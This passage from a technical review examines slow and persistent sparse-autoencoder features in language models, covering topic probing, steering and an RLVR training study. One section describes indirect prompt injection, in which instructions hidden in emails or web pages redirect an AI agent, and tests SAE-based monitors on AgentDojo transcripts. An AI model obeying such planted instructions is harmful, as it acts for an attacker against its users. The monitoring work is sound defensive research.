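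Part of the trend may come from the set-up. Every SAE had 16,384 features and about 20 new strengths per token, but larger models have longer activation vectors, so this budget was probably tighter for them. A tighter budget could increase reliance on memory, because a feature carried over from the previous token doesn't count toward the 20 new strengths. The coefficients could then rise even if information lasted no longer in the larger models. Training with budgets that give every model the same variance explained would test this.

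### A smooth state from jumpy strengths

By the smoothness score, the slowest 1% of features on Gemma look exceptionally smooth, with 0.034 for their states. Ordinary SAEs score around 0.13 to 0.15. But the strengths that feed these states score 0.263, which is rougher than an ordinary SAE. The smoothness comes from averaging, and a line of algebra shows how much of it to expect:

$$h_{j,t} - h_{j,t-1} = (1-\lambda_j)\,(a_{j,t} - h_{j,t-1})$$

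The update multiplies every jump by $1-\lambda_j$. The ratio of the two scores is $0.034/0.263 \approx 0.13$, which a coefficient of $\lambda_j = 0.87$ would produce for features that switch on from zero. The slow Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list have coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92.

The 0.263 figure doesn't prove that slow features switch on and off more often than others, because a slow feature needs large strengths to move its state and the smoothness score grows with scale. Measuring the lengths of their runs would test this directly.

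### Counting consecutive tokens

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how long features stay active in ordinary, publicly released SAEs for five models: Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each feature, they averaged the number of consecutive tokens on which it was active, then took the median over the features in each layer. In all five models, the median rose with depth, then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers.

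Frequent features have longer runs by chance alone. A feature that is active at random on a share $p$ of tokens has an average run of $1/(1-p)$ tokens, which is 1.1 for $p = 0.1$ and 2 for $p = 0.5$. To control for this, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the positions within each text, which preserves how often each feature is active. After shuffling, the increase in run length with depth largely disappeared, so features in deeper layers last longer than their frequency alone would explain. This effect of depth is another reason to be cautious about the model-size trend, which uses only one layer per model.

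They also offer an explanation, which they tested on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. A tree of hidden variables generates each sentence, and variables higher in the tree govern longer stretches of it. In the fourth layer of a small transformer trained on these sentences, the codes of three such variables made tokens similar for exactly as long as each variable's stretch lasted, up to 1, 3 and 7 tokens back. Together these codes accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured similarity, depending on the distance. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that such hierarchies typically produce power-law correlations, so a similar structure in real text could explain the slow decay that Luo and colleagues measured. A persistent SAE matches this structure imperfectly, because its states fade gradually and cannot reset when a stretch ends.

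A feature can be active on many tokens without staying active for many tokens in a row. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These features are not accidents of training, because an SAE trained after they removed the space these features occupy learned almost no new ones. Some make next tokens that begin with a certain letter more likely, and nothing suggests that these stay active for long runs. Others, mostly in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, stay active over long runs of consecutive tokens.

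Features that persist for a whole passage don't have a fixed meaning, and can stand for whatever that passage is about. In one text, a pair of features with opposite directions seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and had another language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. At most 5% of the judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

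### After the feature falls silent

Empirical persistence counts every later token, including those where the feature is still on, so it can't show by itself that a direction outlasts its feature. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested this more directly. They took the longest runs of the most persistent features, removed the feature's direction from the activations during the run, and measured how much less similar those activations became to the activation at a reference token. When the reference token comes after the run, the similarity can fall only if the reference token's activation still has a component along that direction. The table gives the change in similarity on the Pile.

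| Model | Reference is the last active token | One token later | Three tokens later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | −12.2% | −8.4% | −7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.8% | −4.2% | −3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.4% | −2.1% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2% | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9% | −0.4% | +0.2% |

The effect in the first column is close to guaranteed because the feature is active at both ends of each comparison, so the later columns are more informative. In four of the models, a third to two thirds of the effect remains after the first silent token, and much of that remains two tokens later. In Gemma 2 2B, almost none of the effect remains after the first silent token.

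The type of SAE may explain part of the difference. Both Gemma SAEs use a fixed threshold for each feature, so a feature goes silent only when its own signal weakens. The other three use TopK, where a feature also goes silent when enough others are stronger at that token, even if its own signal hasn't changed. TopK would also help explain the scattered activity that *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports. A slowness prior could fill the gaps TopK creates with signal that is still in the activation, but in Gemma 2 2B the signal is mostly gone when a feature goes silent.

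## Does slow mean semantic?

Researchers look for slow features mainly because they expect them to capture meaning. Bhalla and colleagues argue that meaning develops smoothly over a text while syntax depends on nearby words, so an SAE with slow features should represent more of the meaning. To test this, we count a feature as semantic if it stays the same when someone rewords or translates the text, and changes when the meaning changes.

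Even if meaning were always slow and syntax always fast, slow features might not be semantic, because a text might have slow properties that are neither. The conclusion follows only if every property of a text is either semantic or syntactic. Bhalla and colleagues don't state this premise, but they take it for granted when they describe the two parts of their dictionary as semantic and syntactic. But their list of what shapes a speaker's words includes accent and style, which are slow and fit neither label.

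### A topic model joined to a model of syntax

The contrast between slow meaning and fast syntax comes from work in 2004, when Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Integrating Topics and Syntax*, combined two kinds of statistical model. Their model generates a document $d$ one word at a time:

1. It picks a class $c_i$ for word $i$, with probabilities that depend on the class of the previous word.
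2. It picks a topic $z_i$ from the document's own mix of topics, $\theta_d$.
3. If $c_i$ is the one class reserved for content, the word comes from the vocabulary of topic $z_i$. Otherwise it comes from the vocabulary of class $c_i$, and the topic has no effect.

Griffiths and colleagues fitted this model to about 38,000 documents, with 200 topics and 20 classes. The model received only the words in their order, with no information about grammar or meaning. The classes it found included prepositions, pronouns and past-tense verbs, and one of the topics contained "blood", "heart" and "lungs". This is good evidence that syntax and subject matter produce statistical patterns that extend over different distances in text.

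It is weaker evidence for slowness. The model draws each word's topic separately from a mix that stays fixed for the whole document, so two neighbouring content words are no more likely to share a topic than two content words ten pages apart. This dependence is long-range, but the topic can change at every word, so comparing distant tokens would suit it better than penalising change between neighbours.

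The division between syntax and content also depends on the collection of documents. When Griffiths and colleagues fitted the model to 1,713 papers from a machine learning conference, it assigned "model", "algorithm" and "network" to the syntactic classes, because all the papers use them. The topics contained the words whose use varied from one document to another. "Semantic" here means "different between documents", as it does for a contrastive loss whose negatives come from other texts. If some of the papers had been in French, French would probably have become a topic.

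### Speed and meaning can come apart

All four combinations of speed and meaning occur in ordinary text:

| | Semantic | Not semantic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | The subject of a page | Formatting, the source website, the language of the text |
| Fast | A negation, a person named once | A comma |

The language of a text is about as slow as a property can be. A page may move from plants to soil to rainfall while staying in English, so a ranking by slowness would place "English" above any of those subjects. Yet translating the page would change its language but not its meaning. Layout and source can also stay the same while the subject changes. For example, a recipe website may use the same headings and friendly tone on every page, whatever the dish.

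Conversely, a feature can be semantic without being slow. Removing "not" from "The tests did not find lead in the water" reverses the claim but changes neither the subject nor the style. A language model may carry the negation forward to "lead" and "water", so a feature for negated statements could last for several tokens, which is still short compared with a page. A name mentioned once can matter just as much, for instance if it identifies who is accused of a crime.

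Trained dictionaries contain such cases too. In a temporal SAE the high-level group comes first, so a feature's number shows which group it belongs to. In the list Bhalla and colleagues give for Gemma 2 2B, the high-level group includes a feature automatically described as "words related to Colorado or colon" (number 2,322), which are related by their spelling. The low-level group includes "vaccines" (number 10,213) and "the concept of life" (number 12,301). These are only illustrations, because automatic descriptions are unreliable and being in the high-level group doesn't guarantee that a feature is slow. In the persistent SAE for the same model, a feature for the legal terms of software licences has a persistence coefficient of 0.001. It responds to a subject, but carrying over its earlier activation did nothing for reconstruction.

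Luo and colleagues also measured which kinds of word activate fast and slow features. They sorted the features into fifths by persistence coefficient and compared how often each fifth was active on each kind of word with how common that kind is. Fast features were active more often than expected on nouns, and slow features on punctuation and conjunctions. If slow features simply responded to meaningful words, one would expect the reverse.

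Luo and colleagues explain this with studies that found that language models gather context at punctuation marks. An activation at a comma could then contain the subject of the sentence, although a feature for the comma itself would not. Style is another possible explanation, because a running average of activity at commas measures how densely a text is punctuated. The slowest fifth is also a broad group, and on Pythia most of its features lose more than half their state at each token.

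### Slow and fast bands in BERT

An early experiment on a language model seemed to support the link between slowness and meaning. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, took activations from BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions, and treated each of their 768 numbers as a signal over the tokens. They wrote each signal as a sum of cosine waves. For a text of $N$ tokens, the weight of wave $k$ is

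$$f^{(k)} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x^{(n)} \cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{N}\Big(n + \frac12\Big)k\Big]$$

They then deleted all waves outside one of five bands, turned the rest back into activations, and trained a simple classifier on the result.

- Classifying a word's part of speech worked best with the fastest band, though the unfiltered activations did better still.
- Classifying what an utterance does, such as apologising or hedging, worked best with the middle band, which did about as well as the unfiltered activations.
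- Classifying the topic worked best with the slowest band, which did much better than the unfiltered activations.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fast variation in the activations makes the topic harder to recognise. However, the slowest band contains only $k = 0$, the average over the whole text, and $k = 1$, which makes half an oscillation from beginning to end. After this filter, every token has almost the same vector, so the classifier receives a summary of the document instead of the activation for one word. That would help with topics even if none of the 768 numbers varied slowly before filtering.

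The band lengths that Tamkin and colleagues give are also too short by a factor of four. They state that wave 8 in a 512-token text has a period of 32 tokens, but the formula gives $2N/k = 128$. Their fastest band therefore covers periods of about 2 to 8 tokens, not 1 to 2, and can include patterns as long as a phrase.

They also continued BERT's training with filters that restricted each fifth of the numbers in the last layer to its own frequency band. Topic accuracy rose from 32% to 51%, and part-of-speech accuracy fell slightly, from 95.9% to 94.4%. The slowest fifth alone reached 45% on topics and 17% on parts of speech. The fastest fifth reached 84% on parts of speech but only 5% on topics, which is no better than guessing among 20 topics. The separation by speed is clear, but the "topic" label was the newsgroup each message came from. Newsgroups differ in their regular authors and habits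 as well as their subjects, so the label reflects source as much as meaning.

### Subject probing

Luo and colleagues tested whether a few slow features are enough to tell what a passage is about. They joined equal-length segments of exam questions from five subjects, including abstract algebra and European history, so that the subject changed at each boundary. They then trained a linear probe to identify the current subject at every token, and tested it on separate documents. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it gives a token from the right subject a higher value than a token from another subject. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

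The table shows the results on Gemma 2 2B for probes that could use 1%, 10% or all of the features. The variance explained is for the original decoder.

| Features | Variance explained | AUC, 1% | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
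| The same, averaged with λ = 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| The same, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The same, averaged with λ = 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The slowest 1% of the persistent SAE's features (164 features) reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1%. Adding the other 99% raised the AUC by only 0.03. Luo and colleagues found the slow features without any subject labels, and these features did almost as well as features chosen with the labels.

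A random 1% of features is an easy baseline to beat, though. If an SAE has 20 active features per token, an average of 0.2 of them fall in the sample, so the probe's input is all zeros for at least four out of five tokens. The states of slow features stay above zero long after the last activation, so a probe on those features nearly always has nonzero input.

### Averaging makes topics easier to read

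The lower half of the table has the more important comparison. There, Luo and colleagues probed the BatchTopK features after averaging them over time. With λ = 0.9, averaging raised the AUC for the full dictionary from 0.79 to 0.91, the highest in the table and well above the persistent SAE's 0.83. Averaging changed only the number of tokens that contributed to each value, and the features still came from an SAE trained on single, shuffled tokens.

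Averaging can make a feature predict the subject of a text even if the feature has no connection in meaning to that subject. Suppose a comma feature is active on 8% of the tokens in history questions and 2% in algebra questions (both figures are invented). At a single token, it separates the two subjects with an AUC of 0.53. Averaging with λ = 0.9 reduces noise about as much as a plain average over 19 tokens, which would raise the AUC to 0.79 if commas occurred independently of each other. The average is slow and predicts the subject quite well, but it only measures how often commas occur.

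Topic probing therefore can't show that a dictionary has found semantic features. The fact that the averaged SAE explains only a quarter of the variance doesn't change this, because the probe takes the averages directly as input and never uses the decoder.

Averaging over more tokens can lower the AUC. With λ = 0.99, the average covers about 200 tokens and the AUC falls to 0.87, probably because the state takes 69 tokens to lose half of what it retained from the previous subject.

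But averaging doesn't explain the whole result for slow features. Even after averaging with λ = 0.9, a random 1% of the BatchTopK features reached only 0.64, far below 0.80. With a learned λ for each BatchTopK feature, the slowest 1% reached 0.56 at best. Training the features and their coefficients together seems to concentrate information about the subject in a small part of the dictionary. The slow features may be active more often than a random sample, though, so it is less clear how much of their advantage would remain after controlling for frequency. A fairer baseline would use features that are active equally often and average them equally strongly. It would also help to probe the same 164 features before averaging, because their token-by-token strengths showed almost no difference between subjects in the spliced sequence of four sentences.

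The labels are also ambiguous, because a probe can tell some subjects apart by their format. In this exam collection, the European history questions quote long passages from historical documents, while many algebra questions ask about a pair of numbered statements. This difference in format may be why European history was the only subject that stood out in the map of the temporal SAE's high-level features on Gemma.

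### Preferred answers are shorter

Labels that apply to a whole text cause similar trouble outside probing. Bhalla and colleagues used their temporal SAE to study HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared two chatbot answers and chose the better one. They took the first 1,000 pairs, averaged each feature over each answer, and looked for features that were stronger in the rejected answers.

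The data was about harmful requests, and some of the features with the largest differences reflected that, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others were "legal and formal language", "quotes and speech" and "transition words and phrases". The feature for "the word the" had a slightly larger difference than the one for violence, although raw differences also depend on each feature's scale.

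Bhalla and colleagues traced the second group to length. The rejected answers averaged 49.2 tokens, 30% more than the chosen answers' 37.8. Often both answers were poor. One complied with a harmful request at length, with quotations and references, while the other was a single irrelevant sentence, which people preferred. Among the features Bhalla and colleagues examined, those they suspected of tracking length correlated more strongly with the difference in length than those related to harm did.

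They count this as a success for the method, with some justification. A model trained on these preferences might learn that short answers are good, and the temporal SAE helped reveal the problem. The top-ranked features from a Matryoshka SAE, such as one for bicycle parts, had no obvious connection to the data. But someone who saw only the descriptions could conclude that people dislike formal language, which the data don't support.

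Slow features are especially prone to this kind of confusion. A feature that is constant throughout an answer has one value per answer, and so do the answer's length, tone, source and label. A 500-token answer then provides one observation instead of 500, which leaves fewer chances to tell the feature apart from a property that happens to correlate with it. Features that vary within an answer can at least be compared across its sentences. It is easy to control for length by comparing answers of equal length or cutting both answers in a pair to the same number of tokens.

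### A test for meaning

Despite the objections, if a feature stays active over many tokens without any averaging, those tokens very probably have some context in common. Testing whether that context is meaning requires texts in which meaning varies independently of everything else that persists across tokens.

One could write texts on several subjects, each in two languages and two layouts, so that every combination occurs equally often. For each feature, one would then calculate how much of its variance between texts comes from the subject. The table shows invented average strengths for three features, with layout left out for simplicity.

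| Feature | Plants, English | Plants, French | Law, English | Law, French | Share due to subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 99% |
| B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | under 1% |
| C | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33% |

All three features could be equally slow. A follows the subject in both languages, so it is semantic by the definition above. B responds to English. C is active only for English texts about plants, which suggests that it depends on particular English words. A and C would be equally useful to a probe for "plants" trained only on English texts. The test requires a language model that is competent in both languages. For a model that isn't, the texts could be reworded instead of translated.

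Subject matter is only part of meaning, so the test should also include pairs of sentences that differ only by a "not" or a name. A dictionary that represents what a text claims should give different codes for the two versions, ideally also at tokens after the change. The averaged BatchTopK SAE should serve as a baseline on the same tests.

Luo and colleagues ran something close to part of this test on Gemma. They followed a segment of exam questions with a new document, either on the same subject or on a different one. Because the document was new in both cases, a feature that only identified the original document would be no more active when the subject stayed the same. For each feature active in the first segment, they looked at the eight features most often active near it. These were more active when the subject continued, even up to 256 tokens into the new document. The original feature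 showed a smaller effect, and random features with similar frequency and persistence showed none. So groups of features carry information about the subject beyond a single document. But the experiment was not limited to slow features, and questions on the same subject still shared their format.

Intervening on a feature can also provide evidence. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened about 30 features in Gemma, one at a time, and had another language model grade the resulting text for coherence and for the intended concept. Features from the temporal SAE gave a better balance of the two than features from Matryoshka SAEs. Strengthening a "medical case reports" feature, for example, made Gemma write about patients with kidney disease in the style of a case report, giving their ages and medical histories, so subject and genre changed together. Repeating the intervention on a prompt that calls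 for a poem or a dialogue would show whether the medical subject appears without the genre.

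## Which features a slowness prior favours and suppresses

A reward for similarity between adjacent tokens doesn't depend on what a feature means. It depends on how long the feature stays active and how common it is. The linear version of the temporal SAE's contrastive loss makes this precise, because it rewards the covariance between a feature's strength at one token and at the next, pooled over many texts. Take a feature that is always either off or at strength 1, with an average run of $L$ tokens, active on a share $p$ of all tokens. Ignoring the scaling of codes to length one, the covariance is

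$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right) - p^2$$

The first term is the share of adjacent pairs in which the feature is active at both tokens. Dividing by $p$ gives the reward per active token:

$$r = 1 - \frac{1}{L} - p$$

The reward increases with a feature's mean run length $L$ and decreases with the fraction $p$ of tokens on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on randomly scattered tokens has $L = 1/(1-p)$, so its reward is zero.

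### Eight kinds of feature

The table applies the formula to invented but plausible values. "Measured" means an experiment on a temporal SAE supports the verdict, and "inferred" means the verdict follows only from the loss.

| Kind | Feature | $L$ | $p$ | $r$ | Verdict | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | "plant biology" | 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Favoured | Measured |
| Register | "formal prose" | 100 | 0.30 | 0.69 | Favoured | Inferred |
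| Speaker role | "assistant's turn", in chat data | 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Mildly favoured | Inferred |
| Recurring entity | "Darwin", on the name only | 2 | 0.001 | 0.50 | Mildly favoured | Inferred |
| Recurring entity | "passage about Darwin" | 20 | 0.01 | 0.94 | Favoured | Inferred |
| Part of speech | "noun" | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0 | Suppressed | Measured |
| Bracket matching | "closing bracket" | 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Suppressed | Inferred |
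| Bracket matching | "inside brackets" | 10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Favoured | Inferred |
| Position | "first 20 tokens of the text" | 20 | 0.02 | 0.93 | Favoured | Inferred |
| Position | "first word of a line" | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Suppressed | Inferred |
| One-token event | "wait", at a change of mind | 1 | 0.001 | −0.001 | Suppressed | Inferred |

The loss compares whole codes, so it can penalise a token-local feature even when that feature's own reward is near zero. If two adjacent codes contain only the same topic feature at strength 1, their cosine similarity is 1. If each code also has its own token-local feature at strength 1, the similarity falls to 0.5. Training can raise it again by weakening the token-local features, unless they are needed for reconstruction.

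The strongest evidence is for topics, which a slowness prior favours, and parts of speech, which it suppresses. Probes trained by Bhalla and colleagues support both claims, although the standard version suppressed parts of speech only slightly.

The only evidence that the prior favours register is one example, a temporal SAE feature for "legal and formal language", and an ordinary SAE may well have such a feature too. Whether the prior favours speaker role depends on the training texts. Assistant turns are rare in books and web pages, so the role helps to identify a token's right partner. In chat data the role helps less, because about half of the unrelated tokens in a batch also come from an assistant's turn.

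When an entity recurs in a passage, the prior favours a feature that stays active throughout over one that activates only on the entity's name. This could make it harder to tell who did what. In a letter from Darwin to his teacher Henslow, for example, features for both men might stay active for the whole letter, so the features at a given word would no longer show which of them the sentence is about.

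In bracket matching, a slowness prior should favour a feature that tracks whether a bracket is still open and suppress one that marks a closing bracket. A closing bracket lasts for one token, while the open state lasts until the bracket closes, and a model needs to track that state to know that a closing bracket is due. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* provides weak evidence that features for such brief markers survive. It compares an ordinary SAE with a temporal one on a mathematical model, and reports that 2,741 temporal features and 2,432 ordinary ones activated most strongly on a LaTeX delimiter, a marker used to typeset formulas. However, the count doesn't separate opening delimiters from closing ones, and it covers the whole dictionary, most of which may not be subject to the contrastive loss.

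Position in the text may be the least desirable information that a slowness prior favours. The two tokens of a pair are always adjacent, while the negatives, which are tokens from other texts, come from arbitrary positions, so a feature that encodes only position helps to identify the pair. The extreme case is Wiskott's optimal signals for slow feature analysis, which are cosine waves that encode only time. Drawing the negatives from the same position in other texts would remove this advantage. Counters that restart with every line or list item change much faster, so the prior favours them less. However, Bhalla and colleagues saw activity that repeated with each answer option in a multiple-choice question, so a temporal SAE can still follow some structure of this kind.

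A change of mind in a chain of reasoning is the hardest case for the prior because it may take up only one token. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the temporal SAE detected these changes poorly, but so did plain BatchTopK, so the test doesn't show that the prior caused the failure. Work on a new plan after the change can last for many tokens, and the loss would favour a feature for that plan.

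### Penalised everywhere, in part, or not at all

How strongly a slowness prior suppresses fast features depends on which features it applies to. If it applies to the whole dictionary, every feature that could carry fast information is penalised. Activations contain a lot of information about the current word, and leaving it out increases the reconstruction loss, so training has to trade slowness against reconstruction. No SAE in these studies was built this way, but the drop in variance explained when Luo and colleagues averaged every feature of a finished SAE over time gives an idea of how much reconstruction would worsen. Training with a penalty from the start would presumably worsen it less, since the features could adapt.

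When the slowness penalty applies only to a reserved part of the dictionary, as in the temporal SAE, fast features can move to the rest. Someone who monitors only the high-level group will therefore miss much of the syntax, though most of it is still present in the other features. Less visibly, slow features also limit how many fast ones can be active, because the two groups share a total of about 20 active features per token. If 12 slow features stay active throughout a passage, only 8 others can represent everything specific to the current word.

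The persistent SAE has no penalty, so training can remove a feature's memory if the memory doesn't help. On Gemma, a feature for the word "In" at the start of a sentence has a persistence coefficient of about 0.000002, which makes it practically an ordinary SAE feature. Fast features are suppressed only when someone selects the slowest 1% of features and ignores the rest, which can be reversed without retraining.

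### Context stored at punctuation

All three designs are meant to find context that is present across many neighbouring tokens. But a transformer can store the content of a sentence in the activation at the full stop, and later tokens can retrieve it from there through attention, so the tokens in between need not contain it. A feature for this stored content would be active on one token per sentence, and the contrastive loss would treat it like any other feature for full stops, however important it was to the model.

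The tendency of slow features to be active at punctuation and conjunctions, and of fast ones at nouns, bears on this. For the features $Q_q$ in one fifth of the persistence ranking and the tokens in one of six categories $c$, Luo and colleagues computed

$$U_{q,c} = \frac{\Pr(\text{token in } c \mid \text{a feature in } Q_q \text{ is active})}{\Pr(\text{token in } c)}$$

If punctuation makes up 12% of tokens but receives 18% of a group's activations, the value is 18/12, or 1.5. Luo and colleagues base their explanation of the tendency on two 2025 analyses, by Razzhigaev and colleagues and by Liu and Ding. They summarise these as showing that words with a mainly grammatical role can carry a lot of context, and that structural markers integrate information across sentences.

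The explanation is plausible, but the result doesn't show that the model stores context only at punctuation. If some context were present at commas but absent from the words between them, the carried state would wrongly add it to those words, and training would lower the coefficient. The feature would therefore end up among the fast ones. For slow features that fire mostly at punctuation, the signal along their directions probably stays raised over the following words too, but is strong enough to pass the threshold only at the comma.

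The measure also pools all activations within each fifth, so a few very frequent features can dominate it. A causal test would be more informative, such as stopping later tokens from attending to a full stop, or removing a feature's direction from the activation there, and measuring how much the model's later predictions change.

The RLVR study found the opposite pattern to Luo and colleagues. On its mathematical model, 1,987 features of the ordinary SAE activated most strongly on punctuation or white space, compared with 1,178 in the temporal SAE. The two results are compatible. A contrastive loss doesn't reward a feature for commas, whereas a learned timescale doesn't discourage such features and may even give them a memory. This explanation is tentative because the models and texts differ, and one result counts features while the other counts activations.

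### Are slow features harder to explain?

On the automated interpretability score, the slow features of the persistent SAE did clearly worse than the fast ones.

| Group | Pythia | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent SAE, slowest 1% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Persistent SAE, fastest half | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Persistent SAE, all features | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Temporal SAE, high-level group | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Temporal SAE, low-level group | 0.89 | 0.86 |
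| BatchTopK SAE | 0.91 | 0.87 |

For the persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score only the strengths that the encoder assigns at single tokens. They left the running state, which carries the context, out of the score.

Slow features are at a disadvantage when their descriptions have to predict which tokens activate them. Suppose a feature is active at some of the commas and conjunctions in texts on cosmology. "Cosmology" describes the feature's state well, since that state stays raised throughout the passage, but it poorly predicts which tokens activate the feature. A feature for the substring "function" in JavaScript doesn't have this problem, because the word that activates it is also the whole explanation.

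The temporal SAE offers a rough check on whether slowness by itself makes features hard to explain, since it has no separate state and the score covers everything its features do. On Gemma, its high-level group was smoother than its low-level group, but their scores differ by only 0.01, a smaller gap than one would expect if slowness had this effect. (Pythia is less useful here because the high-level group in that retrained model was rougher.) The comparison can't settle the question, because the high-level group is a fifth of the dictionary and much less extreme than the slowest 1%.

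The scores also don't fall steadily as features get slower. If the overall Pythia score of 0.86 is a simple average, and the faster half of the dictionary averages 0.93, the slower half must average about 0.79. The slowest 1% scored higher, at 0.84. The least clear features on Pythia would therefore be somewhere in the middle, perhaps because they are neither tied to one string nor persistent enough to follow a subject.

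Some slow features may just be vague. One of Gemma's is described as "terms related to cosmology and advanced scientific concepts", which would fit many passages. The examples that Luo and colleagues print all scored above 0.85, so the slow ones on Gemma are clearer than the average of their group. A fairer test would score the state over whole passages and include passages on related subjects, so that a description as broad as "science" would fail. It should also test an averaged BatchTopK feature the same way, because averaging alone could improve the scores.

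### Steering with stable features

Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. They usually add it at every token, which is unnatural for a feature that normally appears on one word in a thousand. The direction of a token-local feature mainly raises the probability of certain next words, and at high strength the model may repeat them. Bhalla and colleagues expected steering to work better with features that are normally active over long stretches of text.

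Stronger steering usually makes the intended concept more visible and the text less coherent. In a test with 30 features on Gemma, features from the temporal SAE's high-level group gave a better trade-off throughout than features from the other SAEs, including the best publicly available SAE for the same model. They also worked over a wider range of steering strengths. The other SAEs needed careful tuning because steering had no effect below the right strength and produced broken text above it.

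The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because it compares features from a group meant to be high-level with features from dictionaries that have no such group. Bhalla and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that ordinary SAEs steer well if one selects the right features. Testing the most persistent features of an ordinary SAE would show how much of the gain comes from selection. Including methods without SAEs would also help, since even simple baselines steered better than SAEs on the AxBench benchmark (Wu and colleagues, 2025).

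A slowness prior is a poor choice for steering towards local properties. Bhalla and colleagues note that a user might want to control vowel sounds in poetry or closing brackets in code. Strengthening a stable feature at every token works for changing the subject or tone, but not for placing a bracket at a specific point.

### Detecting injected instructions

Both kinds of feature are useful for monitoring an AI agent. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. The agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor needs a signal that lasts.

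Luo and colleagues tested for such a signal in transcripts from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection attacks. A Llama 3.3 70B agent handled banking, travel and office tasks, and Gemma 2 2B read the transcripts as the monitor. The probe was trained at the end of the untrusted text and had to work up to 350 tokens later. The sample included only failed attacks, because a successful one often ends in an obvious action, such as a money transfer, that a monitor could recognise without having noticed the injection.

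Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal at the injected text. Later in the text, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the states of the slowest 1% of features kept a clearer signal.

The SAE's memory can explain only part of this. The slow Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list have coefficients of at most 0.918, so they retain at most 1.4% of their state after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350. A feature would need a coefficient of 0.998 to keep half its state over 350 tokens. Unless the group contains several features close to the upper limit of 0.999, most of the late signal must come from features activating again, which means that Gemma's own activations still held traces of the injection. An averaged BatchTopK SAE would be a useful baseline here too.

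The traces may also come from the later text. An attack counts as failed if the agent doesn't complete the attacker's task, but the agent may still have started or commented on it. Since the injections came from only two types of attack, the probe may also have learned their typical wording, in which case its results are weak evidence of how it would do on an attack phrased differently.

A second experiment tested whether the features influence the monitor's verdict. Luo and colleagues appended a question asking whether to flag the transcript, and combined the decoder directions of the 128 features with the largest probe weights into one vector $v$. They added and subtracted this vector at the last token of the question, scaled to 10% of the activation's length:

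$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x + \alpha v) - s(x - \alpha v)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the monitor's preference for "yes" over "no", and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The vector from slow features pushed the verdict towards "yes" at every distance, and more strongly than the other vectors did. Vectors from the ordinary SAEs had little effect or pushed it towards "no".

The selection was much stricter for the fast group, though. The 128 features chosen from each group are 78% of the 164 slow features but less than 2% of the 8,192 fast ones, so the fast vector leaves out most of what its probe had learned. The experiment also changes Gemma's activation directly, without involving the carried state, so it shows that these directions matter to the verdict but not that carrying them forward does. Luo and colleagues note that they intervened on a separate monitor and can't say whether the features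 would affect the agent's own actions.

The results favour using both slow and fast features in a monitor. A monitor that used only slow features would be less accurate at the moment the injection appears, which is when the agent is easiest to stop.

### Following reasoning through reinforcement learning

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses a temporal SAE to follow a model through training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each mathematics problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The researchers sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded, then trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easy, medium or hard problems. Training on medium problems helped most, while training on hard ones often did harm because the few rewarded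 attempts were sometimes lucky guesses.

One study trained a temporal SAE with 24,576 features on the final checkpoint of a model trained on easy, medium and hard problems, then froze the SAE and applied it to the other checkpoints to see what had changed inside the model. Thirty-five features grew only when training on hard problems, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Training on medium problems strengthened features for words such as "multiplying" and "substituting". Training on hard problems strengthened features for words such as "therefore" and "is", which appear in long explanations whether or not the reasoning is sound.

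These are mostly features for particular words, and the selection method explains why. It gives feature $i$ the score

$$s_i^{+} H_i^{\alpha} - s_i^{-}$$

where $s_i^{+}$ is the feature's share of all activity on a list of reasoning words, $s_i^{-}$ is its share on all other words, and $H_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how evenly it covers the list. A feature that stays active at a constant strength through a whole solution has about the same share on both kinds of word, so its score is zero or negative. The researchers chose a temporal SAE for its stable features, then ranked them by a score that slow features can hardly do well on.

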